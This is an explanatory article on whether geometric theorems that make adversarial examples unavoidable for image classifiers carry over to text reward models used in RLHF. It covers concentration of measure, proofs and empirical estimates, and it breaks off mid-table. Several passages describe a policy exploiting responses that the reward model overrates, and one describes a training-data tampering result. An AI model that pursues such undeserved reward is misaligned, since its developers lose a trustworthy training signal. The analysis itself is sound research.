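# Do the theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable for images apply to text reward models?

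## Adversarial examples, reward models and the geometry behind the question

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers proposed many defenses, but new attacks soon defeated most of them. In 2018 several groups proved that the problem cannot be solved under certain conditions. If the inputs are spread out in the right way, any classifier that makes some errors has an error close to almost every input.

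Reward models give a numerical score to a piece of text, and developers use the scores to train language models. Reward models also make errors, and a language model trained on their scores tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. Whether the theorems about images explain this drift depends on what exactly they assume.

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They worked out whether raising or lowering each number in the image slightly would make the classifier do worse, then shifted every number by 0.007 in the harmful direction. That is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a human eye, but GoogLeNet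 now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the linear way neural networks combine their inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, then changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. This total can be large even when ε is small, because images have many pixels. On this account, the problem comes from the model, and a less linear model might avoid it. In the 2018 theorems, it comes from the geometry of the inputs. If the theorems apply, redesigning the model helps only to the extent that it makes the model err less often.

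### What a reward model is

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the added layer turns the model's final internal state into the score.

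The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt. A judge, human or AI, has marked one response in each pair as the better; the field calls them "chosen" and "rejected". To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. A score of 4.2 means nothing by itself, because only differences between scores matter, and adding 10 to every score would not change any predicted choice.

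The second stage uses the finished reward model as a target. A language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The starting point of this process is the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for the model that produces the responses). Developers rarely chase the score alone. They maximize

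average score − β × KL(current policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the reference policy. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β leaves it freer to pursue reward. Lambert treats the penalty as a guard against over-optimization, where the score keeps rising after the responses have stopped getting better. The whole procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, is now one component of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Other components include imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

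*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy in RLHF as an adversary of the reward model. No human attacker is needed, because optimizing for high scores will favor responses that the reward model overrates as well as those that deserve their scores. The paper also counts an edit to a rejected response as a successful attack if the edited version outscores the chosen response.

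### Distance, error region and expansion

Asking whether errors lie near ordinary inputs requires a meaning for "near" and a meaning for "ordinary".

A distance assigns a number to any two inputs. For images, researchers have used the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two lists of pixel values, the largest change to any one pixel, and the number of pixels that differ. The last carries over directly to text, as the number of positions at which two token sequences of equal length differ. An "ordinary" input is one drawn at random from a probability distribution, which fixes how likely each set of inputs is. For a reward model, this might be the distribution of responses that the reference policy gives to everyday prompts.

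The error region is the set of all inputs on which the model's output is wrong. Its probability, called the base error, is how often the model errs when nobody is tampering with its inputs. The expansion of a set is the set plus every point within a stated distance of it. If the set is a lake, its one-kilometer expansion is the lake plus the land within a kilometer of the shore.

An adversary who can move an input by at most a distance b can cause an error exactly when the input lies in the b-expansion of the error region. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) therefore defines a classifier's adversarial risk as the probability that an input falls in that expansion. If expanding a small error region slightly is enough to cover nearly all of the probability, then nearly every input has an error close by. This establishes only that the error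 exists, and finding it may take more computation than anyone has.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Not all papers on adversarial examples use the same definition of a successful attack. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by what each one compares. Here, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, h is the model's output and c is the right answer.

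An altered input x′ is an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition if the model's output differs from its output on the original, h(x′) ≠ h(x). It is an adversarial example under the error-region definition if the model's output is wrong for the altered input, h(x′) ≠ c(x′). A further variant compares h(x′) with c(x), the right answer for the original. The definitions agree if the model was right about x and the alteration was too small to change the right answer. Both conditions hold for the panda, so the distinction rarely matters in work with such pictures.

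A classifier that is always right still has adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition. Some inputs lie so close to the border between two categories that a small change carries them across it, and the classifier's output correctly changes too. The same classifier has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition, because it never makes an error.

The opposite mismatch appears in a toy problem from Diochnos and colleagues, where inputs are random strings of bits and a rule outputs "yes" when every bit on its list is 1. Suppose the correct rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 40. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's output takes about 20 bit flips on average, so the rule looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. But an adversary can usually set all 5 bits on the correct rule's list to 1 with two or three flips.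 The right answer is then "yes", but the learned rule almost certainly still outputs "no".

Something similar happens with real classifiers. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. Models that were too insensitive to small changes labeled both images "3", so they misclassified the altered one. The group then tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep the original's correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered images within that limit to change what people saw, the classifier agreed with human labelers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by people. The guarantee still held, because it only ensured that the classifier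 kept the original label, even when people now saw a different digit.

The error-region definition is the useful one for reward models. Inserting "not" into a correct answer can make it false, in which case the score should fall. If the score doesn't change, the reward model has made an error. The drawback of this definition is that it requires a true score for comparison, which is the score a response deserves by the standard the developers want the model to learn.

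### Why almost all of a sphere lies close to half of it

The theorems rest on a fact about high-dimensional space that ordinary experience does not prepare anyone for. Take the northern half of a globe and widen it by a tenth of the radius, which on the Earth means adding a band about 640 kilometers wide south of the equator. The widened region covers about 55% of the surface. Now do the same on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions. A bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, take from earlier work in geometry puts the covered fraction at no less than

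1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

for dimension n and widening ε on a sphere of radius 1. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 that comes to 99.6%.

The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near the equator. A point on the sphere has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates. Its typical size is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.03 in a thousand, so in a thousand dimensions a band reaching 0.1 past the equator covers nearly all of the other half. The same holds for any equator, because the sphere is symmetric in every direction.

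The same holds for any starting set that covers at least half the sphere, even a scattered or stringy one. An isoperimetric inequality, which gives a lower bound on how much a set must grow when it is widened, shows that such a set ends up at least as large as a half-sphere widened by the same distance. The general property is called concentration of measure, which means that slightly widening any set with a fair share of the probability makes it include almost everything.

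The argument still holds when the error region contains much less than half the probability, as it usually does. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) considers a model that errs on 1% of a sphere. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, by the paper's approximation, even that cap must extend down to about 0.1 above the equator to hold 1% of the surface, and most of the sphere lies just beyond its edge. Widening the error region by a short distance therefore makes it cover half the sphere, and a second short widening makes it cover nearly all of it.

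They also trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. But searching along the surface of the inner sphere from random starting points found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other typical point, even though errors were too rare to turn up in testing.

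### Two meanings of "concentrated"

This literature uses "concentrated" in two different senses. Mahloujifar and colleagues call a space of inputs concentrated when it has concentration of measure, and they prove that robust classification is then impossible for any model with a constant base error. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) call a distribution concentrated when nearly all its probability sits in a part of the input space whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. "Low-volume" is a safer name for this second property. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category of the data is low-volume.

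Low volume helps because it can leave room between categories. If cat pictures occupy one small region and dog pictures another, with space between them, a classifier can correctly label each region and a wide margin around it. Expanding the cat region slightly would not reach the dog region, whereas under concentration of measure it would. Low volume alone does not guarantee this separation, because both categories might occupy the same small region. To prove that a robust classifier exists, Pal and colleagues assume the stronger condition that the regions stay mostly separate even after they are expanded.

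The same data can have both properties. The surface of a sphere has no volume in the space around it, and it is also the standard example of concentration of measure. But the two properties have nearly opposite practical consequences, so a reader who meets the sentence "the data are concentrated" has to check which one the writer means. Shafahi and colleagues, whose results are as pessimistic as those of Mahloujifar and colleagues, require that the data not be too concentrated, and by "concentrated" they mean low in volume.

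### What would follow for reward models

If the image theorems held for reward models, then near almost every response a language model might write there would lie another that the reward model misjudges. This would be so whatever the reward model's architecture and however its developers had trained it. More data or training on known attacks would help only by lowering the base error, as Gilmer and colleagues found for their spheres. An optimizer could start from any ordinary response and never have far to go. (Optimized gibberish that scores highly is a separate matter, because it lies far from any ordinary response.)

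The argument works only if the input distribution is spread out. On the sphere, probability covers the whole surface evenly, so a small step in any direction leads to another possible input. Text is not obviously spread out in this way, because most sequences of tokens are not sentences.

It also needs a distance, fixed in advance, under which close inputs are similar in a way that matters. A small enough change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same, but changing one token can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two responses that share almost no words can deserve the same score.

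Finally, under the error-region definition, the argument requires a base error above zero. Reward models almost certainly meet this condition, but the size of their error region depends on how large a discrepancy counts as an error, because a score, unlike a classifier's label, can be slightly or badly wrong.

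## What the inevitability theorems prove and assume

Each of the 2018 theorems is proved by taking a set of inputs, widening it by a short distance and showing that the widened set contains almost all inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues and Gilmer and colleagues widen the error region, so their results apply only to models that make errors. Shafahi and colleagues instead pick one class and widen the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes, which exists even when the classifier is always right. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) does much the same. The choice of set matters for reward models because a change in the output is only a problem if the new output is wrong.

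### The general theorem

The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues covers any collection of inputs that has a probability distribution and a distance. The distance must be the same in both directions, and a detour must never be shorter than the direct route. The theorem assumes nothing about how the model works and, apart from some technical conditions, nothing else about the inputs.

The concentration function, α(b), measures how spread out the inputs are. To find it, take every set that holds at least half the probability, widen each one by b, and see how much probability is still outside. The largest such remainder is α(b). In symbols,

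α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(S_b) : μ(S) ≥ 1/2 }

where μ is probability, S_b is the b-expansion of S, and "inf" means the lowest value over all such sets. Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly along a line of length 1. The left half of the line, widened by 0.1, leaves 0.4 outside, and no other set does worse, so α(0.1) = 0.4. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, α(0.1) is at most 0.0043.

The theorem has two parts:

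- If the base error is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
- In that case, for any second distance b₂, at least 1 − α(b₂) of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The proof starts from the assumption, contrary to the first part, that the b₁-expansion of the error region E contains at most half the probability.

1. Let S be everything outside that expansion. Then S holds at least half the probability.
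2. By the definition of α, the b₁-expansion of S leaves out at most α(b₁).
3. The probability of E is greater than α(b₁), so E cannot fit inside the part left out. Some error x must lie in the expansion of S, which means that some point y in S is within b₁ of x.
4. But x is an error, so y is within b₁ of an error and belongs to the expansion of E. Step 1 put y outside that expansion, which is a contradiction.

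So the b₁-expansion of E holds more than half the probability. This means α applies to it, and expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) of the probability. By the triangle inequality, every point in the resulting set is within b₁ + b₂ of an error, which proves the second part.

If most inputs were far from every error, then every error would be far from all of those inputs, because distance is symmetric. But concentration of measure implies that the points far from a set containing most inputs have very little total probability, and the errors have more than that.

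On the 1,000-dimensional sphere, a base error of 1% exceeds α(b₁) once b₁ passes 0.091. Widening by the same distance again brings the coverage to 99%. So 99% of points lie within about 0.18 of an error, while two random points are typically about 1.6 apart, measured along the surface. Cutting the base error ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, raises the distance only to about 0.25. As Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge, these distances are slightly larger than necessary, because a proof that covers every space cannot use the specific geometry of one. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere would reduce 0.18 to about 0.15.

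Random testing would not reveal any of this. Moving a random point on the sphere a short way in a random direction gives another random point, so a model with a base error of 1% still gets it wrong 1% of the time, even though an error lies close by in some direction. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, report that in several theoretical settings, and in experiments, classifiers are much less vulnerable to random changes than to carefully chosen ones. They conclude that testing a system against random changes is not enough.

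### Any bad event, in any space with concentration

The proof doesn't require E to be a set of errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that it could be any "bad" event with probability above α(b₁). For a reward model, E could be the set of responses that score at least two points too high, but it could also be the set of responses that mention Portugal. If a language model's responses had strong concentration of measure and 1% of them mentioned Portugal, almost every response would be a short distance from one that did. The theorem describes the space of inputs, and the model matters only because it determines which inputs are errors.

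Mahloujifar and colleagues use this freedom to prove a result about tampering with training data. They treat a training set as a single input, and the distance between two training sets is the number of examples that differ. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm has a 1% chance of producing an unacceptable classifier when it trains on 10,000 independently drawn examples. By their formula, an adversary who can see the whole training set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 300 examples, and the replacements can all have correct labels.

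The theorem is useful only where α(b) falls quickly as b grows. Mathematicians have proved this for many families of spaces, called normal Lévy families, in which

α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n)

for dimension n and fixed constants k₁ and k₂, with distances scaled so that two typical points are about 1 apart. Mahloujifar and colleagues list the sphere, the cube, the solid ball, the Gaussian (normal) distribution in many dimensions and the group of rotations. They also list product distributions with Hamming distance, the case closest to token sequences. One of their examples, the set of all orderings of n objects, shows that the coordinates need not be independent: once an object has taken one position, it cannot take another.

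In a normal Lévy family of dimension n, a fixed base error puts nearly every input within a distance proportional to 1/√n of an error. This distance still shrinks towards zero if the base error falls as n rises, unless the base error falls exponentially fast. If distance is instead an unscaled count of changed coordinates, which can be as large as n, an adversary needs to change a number of coordinates proportional to √n. That number grows with n but is a shrinking share of the coordinates.

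Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that "natural" spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not. That may be true of the spaces that mathematicians study, but it is little evidence about data that people produce, and they leave open whether real images have the property.

The property fails, for example, when the inputs form two clusters separated by a gap, each with half the probability. Widening one cluster by a distance b smaller than the gap reaches nothing in the other, so α(b) stays at 1/2 however tightly packed each cluster is. The theorem then applies only to a model that is wrong more than half the time. This restriction is needed because a model whose errors all lie in one cluster can leave every point in the other safe. The theorem may still apply within a single cluster, but only if the model makes errors there.

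### Two concentric spheres

The two-sphere data set of Gilmer and colleagues has exactly this structure. Its spheres are equally likely and have radii of 1 and 1.3, so the general theorem says nothing useful about changes smaller than the gap of 0.3 between them. Gilmer and colleagues instead prove a result for the inner sphere alone. If a model classifies a share p of that sphere correctly, with p at least one half but less than 1, then the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most of the order of

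Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. In 500 dimensions, this comes to about 0.10 for a model that is right 99% of the time and 0.21 for one that errs once in a million.

The formula describes the best case, in which all the errors lie in a cap around one pole. A real network might scatter its errors, which would put them much closer to the average point. Gilmer and colleagues tested this by training 60 networks, using three designs, five amounts of training data and four runs of each combination. The largest design had eight layers and 29 million parameters, and the simplest had a single hidden layer. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum that the error rate allowed. On this data set, at least, the networks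 had no special weakness to small changes beyond what their error rates made unavoidable.

The simplest design also shows why the theorem needs a nonzero base error. This network squares the 500 coordinates (after a rotation), multiplies each square by a learned weight, and compares the sum with a threshold, so its boundary between the two spheres is an ellipsoid. It makes no errors if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on an unlimited supply of fresh points, all 500 weights were in that range, and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere.

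When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training data to a million points, well over half the weights fell outside the range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A typical point has a little of its length along every axis, so weights that are too large and too small roughly cancel out, except at points that lie mainly along one badly weighted axis. Such points are very rare, but an adversary can look for them.

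Moving a point along its own sphere never changes its correct label, so the different definitions of an adversarial example agree on this data set wherever the model classified the original point correctly.

### A version that does not need errors

Shafahi and colleagues prove their theorem without assuming that the model makes errors. They count an image from class c as having an adversarial example within distance b if the classifier gives any point within that distance a label other than c. The theorem requires that the classifier assign c to at most half of the space, which is a mild condition because only one label can take up more than half.

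The points with other labels then make up at least half of the space, and widening that set to include every point within b of it covers nearly all of the space. An image from class c is safe only if it lies outside the widened set, which means the classifier outputs c at the image and at every point within b of it. So the safe images from class c fill a tiny fraction of the space.

That fraction could still contain most of the class if the class were packed tightly enough. Shafahi and colleagues therefore assume a limit, U, on how densely the class can be packed anywhere, compared with an even spread over the whole space. If U is 1, the class is spread evenly over everything. If it is 10, no region holds more than ten times its even share. Multiplying the size of the safe region by U gives the largest share of the class that can be safe:

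- on a sphere of radius 1, with distance measured along the surface: U · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)b²/2)
- in a cube, with straight-line distance: U · exp(−πb²) / (2πb)

The cube is the more realistic setting, because an image is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. To prove the second bound, Shafahi and colleagues convert the cube into a space where every coordinate follows a normal distribution. Converting back to the cube shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Widening a set by b in the cube therefore covers at least as much as widening the matching set by 2.5b standard deviations in the normally distributed space, where the isoperimetric inequality is exact.

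Take a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers. The cube's longest diagonal is about 55. An adversary with a distance of 1 can change every number by 0.018, or roughly 5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If U is 1, the other half of the space reaches everything except what lies beyond 2.5 standard deviations, so at most about 0.6% of the class is safe. (The simplified formula that Shafahi and colleagues print has exp(−2πb²) in place of exp(−πb²), which would give 0.03%. Their derivation does not support the smaller figure, because a factor of one half went missing from a bound on the normal distribution.)

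The dimension n does not appear in the cube's bound, so the bound for a distance of 1 is the same in a million dimensions as in 3,072. But the cube's diagonal has length √n, so that distance is a much smaller fraction of the diagonal in a million dimensions.

### How much depends on the limit on density

In the extreme case U = 1, a class's images are pure random noise, and if every class were like that, nobody could tell the classes apart. Any structure in the images raises U quickly. If 200 of the 3,072 numbers in one class always lie between 0 and 0.5 and the rest are random, U is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. At a distance of 3, the bound guarantees nothing once U passes about 4 × 10¹³.

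A classifier can defend the class in this example by assigning an image to it whenever the average of those 200 numbers is below one half. This rule gives the class half of the cube, as the theorem requires. A typical image in the class has an average of about 0.25, and raising it to 0.5 takes a straight-line change of about 3.5, so nearly the whole class is safe at a distance of 3. No classifier could defend the class without the restriction, which limits fewer than 7% of an image's numbers to half their range.

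A high U does not guarantee safety, though. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that when the data occupy small regions, the assumptions fail and the theory becomes inconclusive.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Much research on images limits the largest change to any one number, often to a few hundredths. Shafahi and colleagues get the same formula for this distance as for straight-line distance, but it guarantees very little at such small values of b. For example, suppose a classifier only checks whether one particular number is above 0.5. If an adversary can change every number by at most 0.03, only images in which that number lies between 0.47 and 0.53 are vulnerable. If images are spread evenly over the cube, that is 6% of them. Shafahi and colleagues found that their bound is close to the best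 possible for this distance, so a better proof would not strengthen it much. They also prove a version for changes to a limited number of pixels, which is the image counterpart of changing a limited number of tokens.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss other cases the theorem might not cover. A classifier that can answer "don't know" might assign labels to only a small part of the space, although an adversary could then make it useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region. When the images lie on a surface with no volume, U is infinite and the theorem does not apply directly. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel, which gives the data volume, and then looking for adversarial examples of the noisy images.

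### Close to a border or close to an error

In a theorem without the base-error assumption, the altered input may be classified correctly. Bastounis and colleagues give an example on a sphere whose northern half is class A and southern half is class B. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a small change can move nearly every point into the other half, which changes the correct classifier's output.

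The example from Bastounis and colleagues shows that most points are close to a border between classes. The classifier makes no error on either side of the equator, because the right answer changes there too. Bastounis and colleagues present the nearby border as a vulnerability of the correct classifier, which is reasonable for an image that looks the same before and after the change.

The same reading applies to reward models. If the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues held for responses sorted into "good" and "bad", most responses in at least one group would be either misclassified or close to a response that the model puts in the other group. This need not alarm a developer, because some small changes, such as inserting "not", really do turn a good response into a bad one. Only a theorem about the error region could show that an optimizer can find undeserved reward nearby, and such a theorem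 again depends on the base error.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues assume that a generator, such as a neural network, produces each image from a list of d normally distributed random numbers. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the list makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, moving the list by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

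The random numbers have concentration of measure, and a smooth generator passes it on to the images. Suppose no class accounts for more than half of the images. For any class, the lists that lead to other classes then hold at least half the probability, and a short widening covers nearly all lists. Smoothness turns this short distance between lists into a short distance between images. The share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

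1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

which is 83% for η = 2L and nearly 99% for η = 3L. Whether 2L is small depends on the size of the images. Fawzi and colleagues scale them so that the average length of an image, as a list of numbers, is about √d. If L is 1, then a distance of 2L is 20% of that length for d = 100, and 2% for d = 10,000. If L grows as fast as √d, the bound becomes useless.

The generator in this theorem could have produced the altered image, so a defense that rejects unnatural inputs would not catch it. Allowing images that the generator could not produce can only make the adversary's task easier, but not necessarily by much. Fawzi and colleagues show how to modify any classifier so that it first replaces its input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. The modified classifier gives the same answers as the original on generated images. To fool it, an unrestricted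 adversary must alter an image by at least half the distance needed to fool the original classifier with generated images.

They also prove that two classifiers share many weak points. If the two disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no class is too close to half of the total, the guaranteed share of images for which the same alteration changes both outputs is only 2δ lower than for a single classifier. With 1% disagreement and an alteration of size 2L, that share is 81%.

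Like Shafahi and colleagues, Fawzi and colleagues do not need a base error. They use the prediction-change definition, so their theorem applies to a perfect classifier and even to human vision. They conclude that if small changes do not fool people, then a smooth generator with a very large d cannot be a good description of natural images. Either the images depend on fewer random numbers, or the generator makes jumps. By the same reasoning, if some judge is known to be robust on a kind of data, that is evidence that the theorem's assumptions are false for that data.

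Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the proof also works under the error-region definition, but that it then requires a base error, as their own theorem does. Fawzi and colleagues say that their result limits the numerical size of a change, not whether people would notice it. They tested the bounds on two collections of small images and found that real classifiers were considerably more fragile than the bounds require.

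### Where the theorems stand in the wider literature

The survey by Bastounis et al. compares twelve rigorous results on adversarial examples, including those of Fawzi et al., Shafahi et al. and Gilmer et al. It lists no method of finding the adversarial examples for these three results. Seven of the other nine come with such a method, usually because they assume more about the classifier or the data.

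Some of the twelve theorems concern particular kinds of network and lead to quite different advice. In one, every accurate network of a certain size is vulnerable even though the classes are well separated. A larger network can be both accurate and stable, so the remedy in that case is a better model.

Researchers still use isoperimetric inequalities to study specific networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies them to image-processing networks with random weights.

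Researchers disagree about how much the geometric theorems explain about real systems. Bastounis and colleagues concede a gap between the theorems and practical computation, but think current theory gives a "plausible high-level explanation" of the weaknesses seen in today's classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the theorem about spheres as a statement about concentration of measure, and says this probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. That doubt seems justified, because the explanation depends on whether real inputs resemble the distributions in the proofs.

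The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that rules of this kind, when they are general and contain no numbers, "must acknowledge the existence of inevitability results". The lack of numbers matters because each theorem links a distance to a share of inputs. A rule that specifies neither cannot be checked against any of the theorems, and it may demand something that no classifier can achieve. But Bastounis and colleagues say that they cover only attacks on image classifiers, so their survey does not show that a reward model must have errors near every response.

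A picture of text is still an image. Higham (2026), who co-wrote the survey, describes a handwritten note that reads "A robot may not injure a human being". After small changes to the scan's pixels, an AI system read "not" as "now", although the note looked the same to people. A reward model receives tokens, so changing "not" to "now" in its input would also change the text for human readers.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes between theorems in which adversarial examples follow from ordinary test errors and theorems in which they follow from the geometry of the problem alone. The table uses the same division. "Wrong output" refers to the error-region definition of an adversarial example, and "changed output" refers to the prediction-change definition.

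| Theorem | Distribution of inputs | Distance | Base error needed? | What counts as an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any, but useful only if α(b) falls quickly | Any | Yes, greater than α(b₁) | Wrong output, or any other bad event |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over each of two concentric spheres | Straight-line | Yes | Wrong output |
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Density of the class at most U times an even spread | Along the surface | No | Output differs from the original's true class |
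| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Density of the class at most U times an even spread | Straight-line and several others; weak for the largest change to one number | No | Output differs from the original's true class |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of many normally distributed numbers; no class above one half | Any standard measure of the size of a change to an image | No | Changed output |

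## Whether real images meet the assumptions

The inevitability theorems apply only where the inputs are spread out enough, and since 2018 several groups have checked whether images are. Their findings also matter for reward models, because an argument carried over from images to text cannot be stronger for text than it was for images.

### Enlarged digits

Networks that classify high-resolution photographs are easier to fool than networks that classify tiny pictures, which led some researchers to suspect that high dimension itself makes defense harder. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 28 by 28 gray pixels, or 784 numbers. They enlarged the digits by replacing every pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. An image has 3,136 numbers when b is 2 and 12,544 when b is 4, but it contains no more information than the original.

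They proved that enlarging images does not change the fundamental limit relative to image length. Suppose that, for every classifier, at least a share p of the small images in some class have an adversarial example within a straight-line distance ε. Then the same holds for the enlarged images within distance bε, and the converse is also true. Enlarging an image multiplies its vector length by b, so the change is the same fraction of that length in both cases.

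The argument turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other:

- A classifier for large digits can handle small ones if someone enlarges them first. An attack of size ε on the small digit then becomes an attack of size bε on the large one.
- A classifier for small digits can handle large ones if someone first averages each block into a single pixel. Averaging shrinks any change by a factor of at least b, so an attack of size bε on the large digit becomes an attack of size ε or less on the small one.

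So dimension alone does not determine the limit, and any real difference must come from how the data are distributed. Networks with ordinary training were still much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but the proof shows that this was a weakness of the training. When Shafahi and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, the change needed to fool the networks doubled each time the image width doubled, as the limit does. They suspected that these networks were already close to the limit.

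Shafahi and colleagues also compared the digits with CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, to change the data while keeping the dimension nearly the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, almost as many as a digit enlarged to twice its width and height, and both collections have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the density limit U. Neighboring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, which packs the digits tightly and makes U large. Photographs vary more, so U is smaller and the theorem gives a stronger guarantee that adversarial examples exist. But the experiment compared particular networks, and the CIFAR-10 networks may have been easier to fool because photographs are harder to learn.

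Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title, whether adversarial examples are inevitable, is "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, on how distance is measured and on how much the adversary may change the input. They say nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, but they suspect that the limits for complex images are worse than people would expect.

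### Estimating the limit from samples

The exact distribution may be out of reach, but a sample of images can still provide an estimate. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for the error region that an adversary would find hardest to reach. For a base error e and a distance b, the quantity they wanted is

h(e, b) = inf { μ(E_b) : μ(E) ≥ e }

h(e, b) is the smallest probability that the b-expansion of a set can have if the set itself has probability at least e. Any classifier with a base error of e has an adversarial risk of at least h(e, b). If h(e, b) is close to 1, robust classification is impossible at that base error, but if h(e, b) is close to e, concentration of measure does not rule it out.

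Nobody can search through every possible set, and a set with a complicated enough shape could fit the sample without fitting new images. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore restricted the search to simple shapes. When distance meant the largest change to any one pixel, they grouped the most typical images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. For straight-line distance, they built the error region from balls. They proved that with enough shapes and enough images, the best set of this kind comes arbitrarily close to the true limit.

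Any region the method finds is one that a classifier's errors could occupy. Apart from sampling error, the true limit is therefore no higher than the estimate, and a better search can only lower the estimate.

On CIFAR-10, they compared their estimate with a network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, a leading result at the time. The network misclassified 12.7% of ordinary test images. When an adversary could change every number in an image by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, it misclassified 53%. The estimated limit for a similar base error was 29%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was much smaller: 10.7% for the network and 8.3% for the limit.

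Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much lower limits with an even simpler shape. They divided the space with a flat boundary and treated one side as the error region. For normally distributed data and straight-line distance, no set of the same probability grows more slowly as it expands to include nearby points. Their program tries boundaries perpendicular to the directions in which the images vary most.

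They first tested their method on artificial data with a known answer, 784 independent normally distributed numbers. For a set holding half the probability and a change of one standard deviation to every number, the true limit is 84.13%, and they estimated 84.18%. The earlier method found only sets that expanded to cover everything. The table gives both groups' estimates for real images, with distance measured as the largest change to any one number.

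| Images | Largest change allowed | Base error at least | Estimated limit, 2019 | Estimated limit, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
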